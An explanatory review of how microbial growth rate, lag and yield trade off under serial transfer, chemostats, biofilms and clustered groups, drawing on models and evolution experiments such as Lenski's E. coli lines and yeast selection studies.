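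Lin and colleagues also simulated populations over thousands of cycles. Each mutation changed growth rate, lag and yield at random and independently of one another. Growth rates rose and lags shortened, while yield drifted without any trend. In this model a higher yield can spread only as a by-product of a mutation that also speeds growth or shortens lag. By the same reasoning, yield should fall in a flask if the mutations that speed growth tend to reduce it, since nothing selects against the loss. (In one experiment, described in *Trait and plasticity evolution under competition and mutualism*, yeast became less efficient under daily transfer without growing significantly faster.)

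In the simulations, growth rate and lag also became correlated across evolved populations, even though the model assumed no link between a mutation's effects on the two traits. Among populations with the same number of successful mutations, the faster growers had longer lags, because a mutation that worsened one trait could spread only if it improved the other. Among populations sampled at the same time, the faster growers had shorter lags, because some populations had accumulated more beneficial mutations than others. A correlation between growth rate and yield across evolved populations is therefore weak evidence about any constraint inside the cell.

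### When yield changes the outcome

This result depends on how the researcher transfers cells between cycles. Transferring a fixed fraction of the culture keeps D constant. Manhart, Adkar and Shakhnovich (2018), in *Tradeoffs between microbial growth phases lead to frequency-dependent and non-transitive selection*, instead analyse a protocol in which every cycle starts with the same number of cells. A population with a higher yield then has to double more times to use up the food. Yield affects the competition because these extra doublings make growth rate matter more relative to lag.

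Suppose the food would let the fast strain multiply a hundredfold on its own, or the efficient strain 150-fold. With equal lags, the efficient strain still loses at any starting ratio. To break even, it needs a shorter lag. When the efficient strain is rare, the population multiplies about a hundredfold, and a head start of 100 minutes is enough, as in the table. The efficient strain needs 108 minutes when it is common, because the cycle lasts longer.

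With a head start of 105 minutes, the efficient strain gains ground when it is rare and loses ground when it is common, so the mixture settles at about two-thirds efficient cells. With less than 100 minutes the efficient strain disappears, and with more than 108 it takes over. The two strains coexist only within a range of about eight or nine minutes, even though their yields differ by half. The efficient strain survives because of its short lag. Its high yield is a disadvantage, because the food it saves prolongs the cycle and gives the faster grower time to catch up.

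Coexistence of this kind requires two trade-offs. One strain must grow faster, and the other must have both a shorter lag and a higher yield. If the faster-growing strain instead has both the longer lag and the higher yield, either strain can exclude the other if it starts out common enough. A strain that grows more slowly and has a longer lag loses whatever its yield, and Manhart and colleagues conclude that their model contains no pure *K*-strategists.

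When the researcher holds D constant, the two strains no longer form a stable mixture. The number of doublings no longer depends on yield, so the efficient strain needs the same head start to match its competitor whether it is rare or common. The strains can then coexist only if their traits balance exactly, and even then chance will slowly change their proportions.

Manhart and Shakhnovich extended the version of the model with a fixed starting population to many strains. Any number of strains can coexist on one resource if their lag times and the inverses of their growth rates lie on a straight line, so that a given reduction in doubling time always comes with the same increase in lag. Real strains will not fit the line exactly, but even a rough fit can let them coexist for a while.

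### Growth as the food runs low

In these models, growth rate stays constant until the food runs out. In a real flask, growth slows as the food becomes dilute, so a microbe's affinity for the food matters towards the end of each cycle.

Meyer, Gudelj and Beardmore, in *Biophysical mechanisms that maintain biodiversity through trade-offs*, studied three strains of *E. coli* that differed in a protein for taking up the sugar maltotriose. Strains that took up the sugar faster when it was plentiful tended to have a higher Ks, meaning a lower affinity for it. All three strains persisted through 18 days of daily transfers. A model with only this trade-off correctly predicted that all three would persist, but it predicted that the lowest-affinity strain would be the most common, when the highest-affinity strain was. The model matched the strains' frequencies only after they added a rate-yield trade-off,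 which made cells convert sugar less efficiently when they took up a lot of it.

The researchers added the second trade-off after the first model had failed, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. They did run one new test, in which they started a mixture at the proportions the model gave for a stable community and found no sign of a change over seven days. The role of yield in this model is compatible with the formula above, because poor conversion slows a cell's own growth while sugar is plentiful and so changes γ during the cycle. The efficient strain can therefore benefit from its higher yield without keeping the sugar it saves.

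### The chemostat

In a chemostat the food stays dilute all the time. Let c be the concentration of the limiting resource in the vessel and d the dilution rate. A strain's biomass X then changes at the rate

dX/dt = (μ(c) − d)X,

so a strain that lives there alone settles at the concentration where μ(c) = d. With the Monod equation, this concentration is

c\* = Ks · d/(μmax − d).

If strains interact only through food, the winner is again the strain with the lowest c\*, the one that can sustain itself on the most dilute food.

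Yield enters only when one asks how much biomass the winner leaves in the vessel. If the inflowing medium contains the resource at a concentration c₀, the answer is

X\* = Y(c₀ − c\*).

The two strains from the earlier chemostat example need 2.5 and 0.67 mg of sugar per litre to keep up with a dilution rate of 0.2 per hour. Suppose the strain with the poorer affinity has five times the yield, 0.5 against 0.1, and the medium contains 100 mg of sugar per litre. Alone, this strain maintains about 49 mg of biomass per litre and leaves 2.5 mg of sugar per litre. If a few cells of the other strain get in, they grow at 0.36 per hour at that concentration, well above the dilution rate, and take over. Scarcity favours the strain that grows better on dilute sugar, even though its lower yield reduces the biomass by four-fifths, to about 10 mg per litre.

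Competitive ability and yield are easier to confuse when cells use a single metabolic pathway. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* (Wortel, Bosdriesz and colleagues, 2016) shows that cells with the best possible enzyme levels leave the least glucose unused and also produce the most biomass. They produce more biomass because they consume more of the glucose supplied, so a researcher who sees denser cultures evolve in a chemostat cannot conclude that the cells have become better at converting glucose into biomass.

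### Three meanings of abundance

Biologists often say that abundant resources favour fast growth and scarce resources favour efficiency. "Abundant" here can refer to the concentration of food around the cells, whether the cells share that food, or how many times they can double in each cycle.

The resource concentration determines how much affinity matters relative to maximum growth rate. It can also determine which pathway is faster. In Mori and colleagues' model, respiring cells outgrow fermenting ones when lactose is scarce. Whether cells share the resource determines who gets the food that an efficient cell saves. The number of doublings per cycle determines how much growth rate matters relative to lag.

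Adding more food may change none of these. Doubling the sugar flowing into a chemostat roughly doubles the biomass, but the winning strain still holds the vessel at the same c\*. In a flask with a fixed D, twice as much sugar produces twice as many cells after the same number of doublings. The extra sugar adds a doubling to the cycle only if the starting number of cells stays the same.

The distinction helps to explain an apparent contradiction. *Coexistence of competing metabolic pathways in well-mixed populations* (Fernandez, Amado and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which a scarce supply favours the efficient strain, but in the paper's own model scarcity favours the inefficient one. In that model, all the cells share a fixed supply and the fast strain produces a toxin. Without the toxin, the size of the supply would not affect whether fast cells can invade a population of efficient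 ones, because a smaller supply supports fewer cells and each cell's share stays the same.

A smaller supply reduces the amount of toxin because it supports fewer fast cells. When there are few of them, they produce little toxin and drive out the efficient strain. When the supply is large, the toxin builds up, and both strains can persist if it harms the fast strain more than the efficient one. The earlier claim could still be right where a scarce supply means dilute food on which the efficient strain also grows faster.

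### Efficient types that persist in mixed vessels

Toxic by-products can let fast and efficient strains coexist in a mixed vessel because they break the assumption that strains interact only through food. Similarly, in the 2016 model from Wortel and colleagues, ethanol slows fermentation but not respiration, so fermenting yeast do worse as they become more common. An ancestor that uses both pathways can then split into one strain that only ferments and another that only respires. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* describes a related yeast model, in which a toxic substance that builds up during metabolism allows fast and efficient strains to coexist when food arrives in pulses.

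Beardmore, Gudelj and colleagues (2011), in *Metabolic trade-offs and the maintenance of the fittest and the flattest*, drop a different assumption, that offspring inherit their parent's traits unchanged. They model a chemostat with one resource and many types of cell, ranging from slow and efficient to fast and wasteful. Mutations turn each type into a neighbouring one. For some shapes of the trade-off, the fastest-growing type may have neighbours that grow much more slowly, while a somewhat slower, more efficient type has neighbours that grow nearly as fast as it does. On a graph of growth rate against type, the fast type is at a sharp peak and the efficient type is at a lower, flatter one.

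The types on the sharp peak win at low mutation rates, but at high rates they produce too many poor offspring and the types on the flat peak win. Both groups persist at intermediate rates because fast cells lose some of their growth advantage as they become more common. They lower the concentration of the resource, and efficient cells cope better with low concentrations.

Beardmore and colleagues reduce this to a simple model, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the efficient group grows at a rate of 1, and the fast group grows at 1.10 when it is very rare and 1.02 when it makes up the whole population. The fast group also loses twice as much growth to lethal mutations as the efficient group. If the fast group's loss is below 0.04, it takes over, and if the loss is above 0.20, it disappears. If the fast group loses 0.10 and the efficient group loses 0.05, both have a net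 growth rate of 0.95 when the fast group makes up about 62 percent of the population.

Here too, the efficient cells do not benefit from saving food for themselves. When the researchers switched off mutation, a single type excluded all the others. So the model shows an exception to the rule about the lowest c\*, which can fail for groups of related types when mutation is frequent enough.

It is less certain how high the mutation rate must be. Beardmore and colleagues consider the required rates realistic, and they find that the middle range of rates is narrow with one trade-off and generally widens with more. They also point to experiments in which *E. coli* in a chemostat diversified into types with high rates, types with high yields and mixtures of the two. But they built the model partly because earlier work had suggested that selection favouring rare types did not maintain this diversity.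 *The multiplicity of divergence mechanisms in a single evolving population* reports that some chemostat isolates do gain an advantage when rare, for unidentified reasons. Such selection could maintain different types without a flatter peak.

*Modeling microbial metabolic trade-offs in a chemostat* describes an idealised chemostat with several nutrients. In this model, two species can change the nutrient levels until every possible metabolic type grows equally well, so that none can exclude another.

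### What happens after the food runs out

The formula for serial transfer also assumes that cells simply wait once their food is gone. van Dijk, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting the hand that feeds*, simulated cells that keep using energy to maintain themselves, shrink if they can't, and eventually die. The cells' genes, enzymes and transporters could evolve. They first evolved 16 different "wild types" under irregular food supplies, then put each through three runs of serial transfer, 48 in all. Each run lasted 800 transfers, with about tenfold dilution and constant mixing of cells and food.

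The surviving populations ended up in one of two modes. In the fast mode, cells used the food quickly, then shrank to just above the minimum size for survival by the next transfer. In the high-yield mode, cells stayed large enough to divide as soon as fresh food arrived. Both modes depended on the transfer schedule. When the researchers withheld the next transfer, the evolved populations died out much sooner than their ancestors.

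The runs also show that a trade-off can be hidden at first. In the first cycle, wild types with higher growth rates tended to have higher yields, since some were better adapted than others. After 800 transfers, the relation across populations had become negative. Most populations had improved in both growth rate and yield before reaching a point where improving one reduced the other.

Two or more lineages coexisted, at least for a time, in 21 of the 44 surviving populations. In some cases they specialised on different foods or fed on each other's products, but in others one lineage did better while food was plentiful and the other after it ran out. In one such pair, the death rates per time step were about 0.048 for the faster-growing lineage and 0.015 for the slower one. At those rates, 30 time steps without growth would shift the ratio 2.7-fold in favour of the slower lineage. That would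 more than offset growing 20 percent more slowly, which at a tenfold dilution would shift the ratio about 1.6-fold the other way.

In these simulations, van Dijk and colleagues measured "yield" as the total volume of the cells, averaged over the cycle, rather than as biomass per unit of food. A population that died more slowly could so have a higher yield without converting food any more efficiently. Larger cells also have a direct advantage in the model, since they are more likely to win an empty place in which to reproduce. The high-yield mode is therefore evidence that serial transfer can favour survival and readiness to divide, but not that it favours efficient use of shared food.

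In the remaining four runs, mutants with very high growth rates overexploited the medium and the whole population died out. Such mutants appeared so readily in the small simulated populations, where only 500 cells passed through each transfer, that the researchers cut the mutation rate to 30 percent of its earlier value.

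## Models of competition in clusters, biofilms and separate patches

The efficient strain that nearly vanished from the shared flask after ten transfers can win easily if each founder has its own food. It grows 20 percent more slowly than the fast strain but has 1.5 times the yield. Suppose each patch starts with one founder and enough food for 100 fast cells or 150 efficient ones, and a researcher pools the cells between rounds, as with the emulsion droplets. The ratio of efficient to fast cells then rises 1.5-fold per round, or about 58-fold over ten rounds. If the population starts with one efficient cell for every hundred fast ones, more than a third of the cells are efficient at the end.

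### Rounds that end early and patches with several founders

The efficient strain loses this advantage if the round ends too early. If the fast strain doubles every hour, it uses up the food in its patch after 6.6 hours. Pooling the cells at that point would set the efficient strain back as much as one cycle in a shared flask with a hundredfold dilution. The efficient strain's share of the population grows only if the round lasts longer than 8.3 hours, and the full 1.5-fold gain takes 9.0 hours. With a hundred times as much food in each patch, the efficient strain would need 16.6 hours to grow as much as the fast strain.

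Efficient cells also lose their advantage when founders share patches. If founders land independently and at random, the number in each patch follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 0.3 founders per patch, 74 percent of patches stay empty, 22 percent get one founder and nearly 4 percent get more. About 14 percent of occupied patches hold more than one founder. An efficient founder leaves 150 cells when it has a patch to itself, but about 33 when it shares the patch with one fast founder, which leaves 78.

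The table shows what sharing does to the efficient strain when it is rare and every round lasts until the food has gone.

| Average founders per patch | Occupied patches with more than one founder | Ratio of efficient to fast cells after one round, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 42% | 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 57% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.76 |

At an average of 0.3, the gain over ten rounds is about 25-fold instead of 58-fold. The efficient strain can tolerate this much sharing partly because sharing also hurts fast founders, since two in one patch leave 50 cells each instead of 100. Sharing is a greater threat when the yield advantage is smaller. If the efficient strain's yield were only 10 percent higher than its rival's, the same amount of sharing would cut its gain from 10 percent per round to about 3 percent.

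### Using less food as a form of cooperation

In nature, cells that stay close to where they were born can end up in a similar position to founders placed in separate patches. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, argued that making ATP slowly but with a high yield is a form of cooperation, and that it can evolve when cells interact mainly with their neighbours. The cells don't need to recognise or signal to one another. Kreft and Bonhoeffer (2005), in *The evolution of groups of cooperating bacteria and the growth rate versus yield trade-off*, call this cooperation passive because the cells cooperate only by competing less hard for shared food.

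If daughter cells stay near their parent, an efficient cell's neighbours are mostly its relatives, which are also efficient, and they get most of the food it saves. A fast cell and its relatives deplete the food around them. If cells move around a lot, the saved food goes to whichever cell is nearby, as in the flask.

The 2001 work compared cells that only respire with cells that also ferment, as muscle cells and yeasts do. According to Kreft and Bonhoeffer, it assumed that respiration gave 32 ATP per glucose and fermentation 2, but that fermentation could consume glucose up to a hundred times as fast. Amado, Fernández and colleagues (2016) summarise the outcome in *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model*. In a well-mixed environment, the strain that made ATP more slowly always died out. In a spatial one, it won when food was limited and lost when food was abundant.

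Pfeiffer and colleagues also suggested that the high yield of respiration helped single cells evolve into simple multicellular organisms. Pfeiffer and Bonhoeffer explored this idea in *An evolutionary scenario for the transition to undifferentiated multicellularity* (2003). They used an individual-based model, in which the programmer specifies how each cell behaves and the population's behaviour follows from those rules. The cells live on a grid, with at most one per square. Food lands on random squares and then diffuses. Some cells carry a mutation that keeps daughters attached to their parent, so the model has clustering and non-clustering versions of both fast and efficient cells.

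Clustering makes it harder for cells to divide in this model. A cell can divide only if one of the four neighbouring squares is empty, which is less likely inside a cluster, and attached cells can't move to empty squares elsewhere. Kreft and Bonhoeffer report that competition for food could still cause clustering to evolve. Cells may also have started to cluster for other reasons. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast as a Model for the Origin of Undifferentiated Multicellularity* proposes that yeast cells in clumps benefit from sharing the products they secrete and from keeping out cells that don't contribute.

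### A simulated biofilm

A biofilm is a layer of microbes growing on a surface and held together by slime. Kreft simulated competition in a biofilm between a fast type and an efficient type, with properties based on the two modes of metabolism in *Holophaga*. The table gives these properties relative to the efficient type.

| | Efficient type | Fast type |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate, μmax | 1 | 2 |
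| Yield | 1 | 0.5 |
| Concentration for half-maximum growth, Ks | 1 | 2 |
| Initial slope of the growth curve, μmax/Ks | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum rate of food consumption | 1 | 4 |

Because the initial slopes are equal, the fast type grows faster at every concentration of food, and the efficient type can't win through better affinity. But the difference in growth rate shrinks as food gets scarcer. By the Monod equation, the fast type grows 83 percent faster when the concentration is ten times the efficient type's Ks, and only 5 percent faster when it is a tenth of that Ks. Where food is scarcest in a biofilm, then, the fast type grows almost no faster than the efficient type but still consumes about twice as much food per unit of biomass.

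Giving both types equal slopes may even disadvantage the efficient one. Kreft could estimate the slopes for only one pair of species, the two lactate fermenters, and the fast species' slope was about 0.7 times that of the efficient species.

Kreft based the model's absolute values on a slow-growing bacterium that lives by oxidising ammonia. Oxygen is the only limiting resource. The simulated surface is 200 micrometres long and 2 micrometres deep, so the biofilm is close to a two-dimensional slice. The well-mixed liquid above it contains 1 mg of oxygen per litre, and the oxygen has to diffuse through 40 micrometres of still water to reach the cells. Cells don't swim, die or use food for upkeep. When they grow and divide, they push their neighbours aside.

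Oxygen flows towards the places where cells remove it, so a cluster of fast cells draws in more than an efficient cluster of the same size. The tallest cluster also gets oxygen first and leaves less for its neighbours, so a small lead tends to grow until the neighbours can no longer catch up. The fast type usually leads at the start. The efficient type wins only if its higher yield takes effect before the fast type gets too far ahead.

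The result therefore depends on how the founders are arranged.

| Founders on the surface | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A block of 10 fast cells beside a block of 10 efficient cells | Efficient type wins |
| 5 of each, alternating | Efficient type wins |
| 10 of each, alternating | Fast type wins |
| 50 of each, alternating | Fast type dominates at first, then efficient cells spread out in fans |
| 1 efficient cell among 19 fast cells | Efficient type wins |
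| 1 fast cell among 19 efficient cells | Fast type fails to take over |

With separate blocks, the efficient type did better in the long run whether each block began with one cell or fifty. Alternating the founders was less favourable to the efficient type because each of its clusters had fast neighbours on both sides. If the clusters were far enough apart, an efficient one still had time to overtake its neighbours, but with 10 founders of each type it did not. With 50 of each, the cells were so crowded that some groups of efficient relatives formed by chance, and these could grow outwards together.

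One efficient founder can beat 19 fast ones, but ten efficient founders lose to ten fast ones. This is because a fast cluster loses more oxygen to fast neighbours than to efficient ones. A larger share of efficient cells therefore leaves more oxygen for the fast clusters, which can help the fast type win.

When Kreft raised the oxygen concentration or made the layer of still water thinner, the fast type gained a larger early lead and began to win at lower densities of alternating founders. This fits the earlier finding that abundant food favours the fast strain in a spatial environment.

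### Why clusters need to break up

Kreft also tested whether each type could invade an established biofilm of the other. A single fast cell always grew faster at first than an efficient cell would have in the same place. But when Kreft replaced a vertical strip of a fast biofilm with efficient cells, the strip expanded, and wider strips did better. A strip of fast cells could not invade an efficient biofilm.

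In another run, Kreft replaced a random half of the cells in an efficient biofilm with fast ones. The fast cells did slightly better at first, but clusters of relatives began to form again within two weeks, and by the tenth week the efficient type was winning.

Efficient cells can become more common overall even while their share falls in every cluster. In an invented example, two clusters start with 100 cells each, of which 90 are efficient in the first and 10 in the second. The first grows to 1,000 cells, 85 percent of them efficient, and the second grows to 300, 5 percent of them efficient. The efficient share has fallen in both clusters, but it has risen from 50 percent to about 67 percent across the two combined, because the mostly efficient cluster grew much more. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

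Clusters can't protect efficient cells indefinitely, because fast cells keep gaining inside each cluster. Kreft argues that clusters must sometimes break up into single cells that found new ones, which Kreft and Bonhoeffer call a purification step. A fast cell that founds a cluster then has only its own wasteful descendants for neighbours, while an efficient cell founds a cluster free of fast cells. The egg has a similar effect in animals, because every cell in the body descends from it. Kreft did not simulate repeated cycles of break-up and regrowth, and the 2003 grid model did not address how a purification step might evolve.

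How often clusters need to break up depends on how quickly fast mutants take over. Suppose one cell in a million in an efficient colony is a fast mutant, with the growth rates from the patch example. After the efficient cells have doubled 20 times, about one cell in 31,000 is fast. After 80 doublings, half are. A colony that breaks up early therefore sends out almost only efficient founders, while one that breaks up well after that point sends out mostly fast ones.

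In *The trade-off between rate and yield in the design of microbial metabolism*, Frank (2010) included this competition from mutants in mathematical models of colonies, along with kin selection, which is selection on a trait through its effects on relatives. Frank found that how colonies survive and reproduce strongly influences whether selection favours rate or yield, and that mutants in long-lived colonies push selection towards rate. Slow, efficient growers therefore lose out if a colony's lifetime is too short for them to use the food they saved, as in the patches that the researcher pooled too early, or long enough for fast mutants to take over.

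### Groups that grow and split

In the model from Amado and colleagues, whole groups reproduce. Each group receives an equal share of the total food supply, and fast cells take more of it than efficient ones. Cells divide once they have stored enough energy and die at random. When a group exceeds a set size, it splits in two, and its cells are distributed at random between the new groups. This is a multilevel selection model because cells compete within groups and groups differ in how quickly they multiply.

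The researchers let a population of fast cells settle, replaced one with an efficient cell and recorded how often its descendants took over. They compared this with the frequency expected for a cell with no advantage or disadvantage. When all the cells shared one pool, the efficient cell took over more often than such a neutral cell only under conditions where it would also have won a direct contest for food. When the cells were in groups, it did so under many conditions where it would have lost that contest.

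Small groups helped the efficient cell most. When groups split at a size of five, it took over as much as 60 times as often as a neutral cell. When they split at sizes above about 17, it usually did worse than a neutral cell. The threshold of 17 comes from one set of assumptions about uptake and energy, so it is not an estimate for real microbes.

Efficient cells survive in this model even though groups never break up into single cells, because splitting a small group often separates the two types by chance. If a group of ten contains two fast cells and splits into halves of five, there is a 44 percent chance that both fast cells end up in the same half, leaving the other entirely efficient. In a group of 100 with the same proportion of fast cells, the chance of a purely efficient half is less than one in a million. Large groups would therefore need some other way to produce purely efficient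 groups.

Within a middle range, the efficient cell's chance of success rose as the fast strain became more efficient. The fast cells became stronger competitors, but they also helped the group reach the size at which it split, which gave the efficient cells more chances to end up on their own. Movement between groups had little effect until it became frequent, when the efficient cell's chance of success fell sharply to zero.

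### Relatives as competitors

A disadvantage of keeping relatives together is that they compete with one another. In the patch example, suppose the researcher takes exactly 50 cells from every patch instead of pooling the cells from all patches. An efficient founder still produces 150 cells and a fast one 100, but each contributes 50 cells to the next round, so the higher yield gives no advantage. The extra efficient cells only compete with their own relatives for the same 50 places.

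The importance of this objection depends on whether a more productive group can send out more cells or take up more space. In the original patch example it can, because the researcher pools the contents of all the patches. In the biofilm, cells push outwards, so efficient clusters can use their extra biomass to take up more space. In the grid model, a cell has to wait for an empty square, so relatives block each other much more. Kreft and Bonhoeffer describe this as a worst case for clustering, which makes it more impressive that clustering evolved there.

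Amado and colleagues address the objection. In their model, groups can grow between splits, so a new cell does not have to displace a relative. Groups with more efficient cells can make more energy from their food and so reach the splitting size sooner, and each split relieves the crowding. These answers depend on groups having room to expand, and they would be weaker if the number of groups and cells were fixed.

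Competition among relatives can also favour efficiency. In Kreft's biofilm model, fast cells deplete the oxygen around their relatives more than efficient cells do. Being surrounded by relatives is therefore worse for the fast type, which is partly why a single efficient founder could win among 19 fast ones.

### Which conditions are general

For selection to favour efficiency in any of these models, the food that efficient cells save has to go mostly to other efficient cells, and groups that make more cells have to contribute more to the wider population. For the efficient type to last, something must also keep separating it from the fast mutants that arise within its groups. Founding each patch with a single cell does this in every round of the patch example. Random splitting does it in Amado and colleagues' model, but only if the groups are small.

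Other results depend on the assumptions of particular models. In Kreft's biofilm model, the fast type's victory at intermediate densities depends on clusters that consume more oxygen also receiving more. In the grid model, the food that lands on a square does not depend on which cells are there, and in Amado and colleagues' model, a wasteful group can't take food from another group. Kreft and Bonhoeffer see the agreement between the grid and biofilm models, despite such differences, as a sign that the main result is robust. But both models assume that faster growth comes with a lower yield, so their agreement is not evidence that real microbes face this trade-off.

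The assumption that relatives stay together has some independent support. Nadell, Foster and Xavier (2010), in *Emergence of Spatial Structure in Cell Groups and the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated large groups of cells and found that lineages could separate as a group expanded, without any special arrangement at the start. Kreft cites experiments in which *Pseudomonas putida* cells often moved between clusters, but too few did so to change the overall make-up of the biofilm. However, one study of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* found that cells first grew in separate clusters, then mixed as they crawled over the surface. This mixing would put efficient cells at risk if they depended on having relatives nearby.

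More recent models focus on why cells stay together. In a model from Bonforti and Solé, cells evolve to be more or less sticky while they feed on a patch of food, and the outcome changes abruptly at a critical patch size. *How multicellularity may have evolved without direct benefits* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) describes a model in which cells can evolve to live in groups even if grouping gives them no direct advantage. In a patchy environment, groups may escape competition or make better use of places rich in food. If so, clusters could have evolved first, for reasons unrelated to yield, and selection for efficiency could have followed.

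## Evolution experiments in shared flasks and chemostats

Most of the models described so far assume that a strain can grow faster only by wasting food. Evolution experiments can test this assumption. A researcher lets microbes compete for a shared food supply over many generations, then compares the descendants with frozen samples of their ancestor. If the assumption is right, the descendants should grow faster than the ancestor and have a lower yield. A lower yield without faster growth could be due to chance, because selection in a shared flask does not act directly on yield.

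### Copying speed and nothing else

The most extreme experiment of this kind used no cells. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it. They transferred a sample to a fresh tube 74 times, diluting it 12.5-fold each time, and shortened the interval between transfers in steps from 20 minutes to 5 to favour the molecules that finished copying first.

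Each tube contained 40 micrograms of purified enzyme and the four building blocks of RNA, in a form that already carries the energy for joining them. The temperature was held at 35 °C. During an infection, the virus's RNA has to carry instructions for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube these instructions were an unnecessary burden, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the RNA needed no coat.

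The RNA could no longer produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer, and by the end of the experiment it had lost 83 percent of its length. The table compares the final molecule with the original. The last row is calculated from their lengths.

| | Original RNA | After 74 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 17% |
| Delay before steady copying | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Mass of RNA made per minute, relative to original | 1 | 2.6 |
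| Molecules made per minute, relative to original | 1 | 15 |
| Molecules made per unit of building blocks, relative to original | 1 | about 6 |

Most of the fifteenfold gain in speed came from the RNA's shorter length. At 17 percent of its original length, the molecule would have multiplied about six times as fast even if the enzyme had joined building blocks no faster. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster joining, which Mills and colleagues attribute to a better fit between the RNA and the enzyme.

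Growth rate rose greatly, but yield did not fall. Mills and colleagues did not measure how much material the RNA consumed, but a shorter molecule needs fewer building blocks, so the same supply makes more copies. The experiment is therefore a poor example of a rate-yield trade-off. In exchange for speed, the RNA lost the ability to replicate outside a tube stocked with enzyme. Later experiments with the same enzyme changed the conditions and produced different variants, including some that could copy themselves in the presence of inhibitors.

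### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

The best-known serial-transfer experiment uses whole cells. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations from a single strain of *E. coli*, with glucose as their only sugar. W. W. Norton's *Natural Selection in the Laboratory* describes how his team moves a sample of each population to fresh medium every day, where the cells go through six or seven generations. The populations have now passed 75,000 generations.

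The bacteria adapted quickly at first, but after about 1,000 generations the pace of improvement slowed, eventually to almost a thirtieth of its initial rate. By generation 20,000, the evolved bacteria doubled about 1.7 times for every doubling of the ancestor when the two competed in the same flask.

Vasi, Travisano and Lenski (1994), in *Long-Term Experimental Evolution in Escherichia coli. II*, examined which traits had changed in the first 2,000 generations. The bacteria had a higher maximum growth rate and a shorter lag, but their affinity for glucose and their survival after it ran out had not improved significantly. This fits the theory that growth rate and lag decide most of the competition under serial transfer. The evolved populations also produced fewer cells than the ancestor from the same amount of glucose, but the cells were much larger.

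Yield had fallen when measured by the number of cells, but a population with fewer, larger cells may contain more biomass. If the number of cells falls by 40 percent and their average volume doubles, the flask ends up with 20 percent more biomass.

Later data from the same populations support this. *Long-term experimental evolution decouples size and production costs in Escherichia coli* (Marshall, Malerba and colleagues, 2022) examined populations that had evolved for up to 60,000 generations, by which time the cells were roughly twice as large as their ancestors. Populations of larger cells grew faster and reached a higher total biomass, but at lower cell densities. In this study, faster growth therefore came with a higher yield measured as biomass but a lower yield measured as the number of cells.

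Even biomass measured at the end of a cycle can hide a low yield during fast growth, because *E. coli* can eat the acetate it excreted earlier. A strain that wastes glucose in the first few hours could recover much of the loss before the researcher measures its biomass, so its yield over the whole day might look normal.

### Three tests and one trade-off

In *Experimental tests for an evolutionary trade-off between growth rate and yield in E. coli*, Novak, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2006) looked for a trade-off in these 12 populations after 20,000 generations. Within a population, faster-growing clones (each descended from a single cell) tended to have lower yields. But faster-growing populations did not have lower yields than slower ones, and the researchers did not find yield falling as growth rate rose in each population over time.

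These results can all be true if the ancestor was badly adapted to the flask. For example, an ancestor might grow at 0.50 per hour with a yield of 17 grams per mole of carbon, well below what its metabolism could achieve, perhaps because it makes proteins it doesn't need. Mutations that fix such problems could improve both traits, bringing it to the intermediate route in Wortel and colleagues' model of *E. coli*, with a growth rate of 0.70 and a yield of 20.8. A further mutation could then take it to the model's fastest route, with a growth rate of 0.74 and a yield of 18.6.

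That last step raises growth rate by 6 percent and lowers yield by 11 percent. Comparing only the ancestor with the final strain hides this trade-off, because growth rate rises by 48 percent and yield by 9 percent overall.

The simulated cells of van Dijk and colleagues evolved the same way. Growth rate and yield both improved at first because the cells imported more food or made more building blocks.

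Comparing populations can also hide a trade-off. If some populations have corrected more of the ancestor's faults than others, they will grow both faster and more efficiently, and this positive correlation between rate and yield can cancel a negative one. Clones from the same population share most of their history, and so most of these improvements. They differ by fewer, more recent mutations, which makes a trade-off easier to see.

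The comparison within populations also has weaknesses. One of Lenski's populations split into two types several thousand generations into the experiment, and they still coexisted at generation 18,000. One type has a maximum growth rate on glucose nearly 20 percent higher than the other's. With a hundredfold dilution, that advantage alone would multiply the ratio of the faster type to the slower one by about 2.5 every day. The slower type survives because it gains an advantage when it is rare. Clones from such a population occupy different ecological niches, and a difference in yield between them may come from that specialisation.

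Rabbers and colleagues report that six of the 12 populations evolved unusually high mutation rates, with point mutation rates up to 150 times the ancestor's. If yield fell in one of these populations, the cause could be an accumulation of harmful mutations rather than a trade-off with growth rate.

### Yeast that lost yield

The clearest decline in yield comes from baker's yeast. Jasmin, Dillon and Zeyl (2012), in *The yield of experimental yeast populations declines during selection*, grew several populations on limited glucose for 5,000 generations, some starting as haploids (one copy of each chromosome) and others as diploids (two copies). In clones from the haploid populations, yield at the end of a growth cycle declined over the generations, as measured by both the cloudiness of the culture and cell counts. Clones that grew faster had lower yields, and Jasmin and colleagues conclude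 that mutations that raised growth rate also reduced yield.

The diploids kept their yield at first. After 1,000 to 3,000 generations they became haploid, and their yield fell because haploid cells are smaller. In *E. coli*, by contrast, larger cells meant more biomass, though fewer cells.

This is good evidence that yield can fall during selection for speed. But the diploids' yield fell because they lost half their chromosomes, a change that affects much of the cell's biology at once and may speed up growth for several reasons. The drop in yield therefore doesn't establish that the cells had switched to a faster, more wasteful metabolism.

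Jasmin and Zeyl (2012), in *Life-history evolution and density-dependent growth in experimental populations of yeast*, tested whether a negative relation between rate and yield was genetic. They used eight yeast populations that had evolved on glucose for 5,000 generations, doubling about 6.6 times a day. They took a clone from each population about every 250 generations, 160 clones in all, and measured each clone's growth rate and yield on galactose instead of glucose. In most populations, later clones grew faster on galactose but had lower yields.

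They then let all 160 clones evolve on galactose for about 120 generations. Growth rate generally rose and yield generally fell, and the clones that had started slowest improved most. Growth rate and yield were negatively correlated among the clones, both within each population and across all of them.

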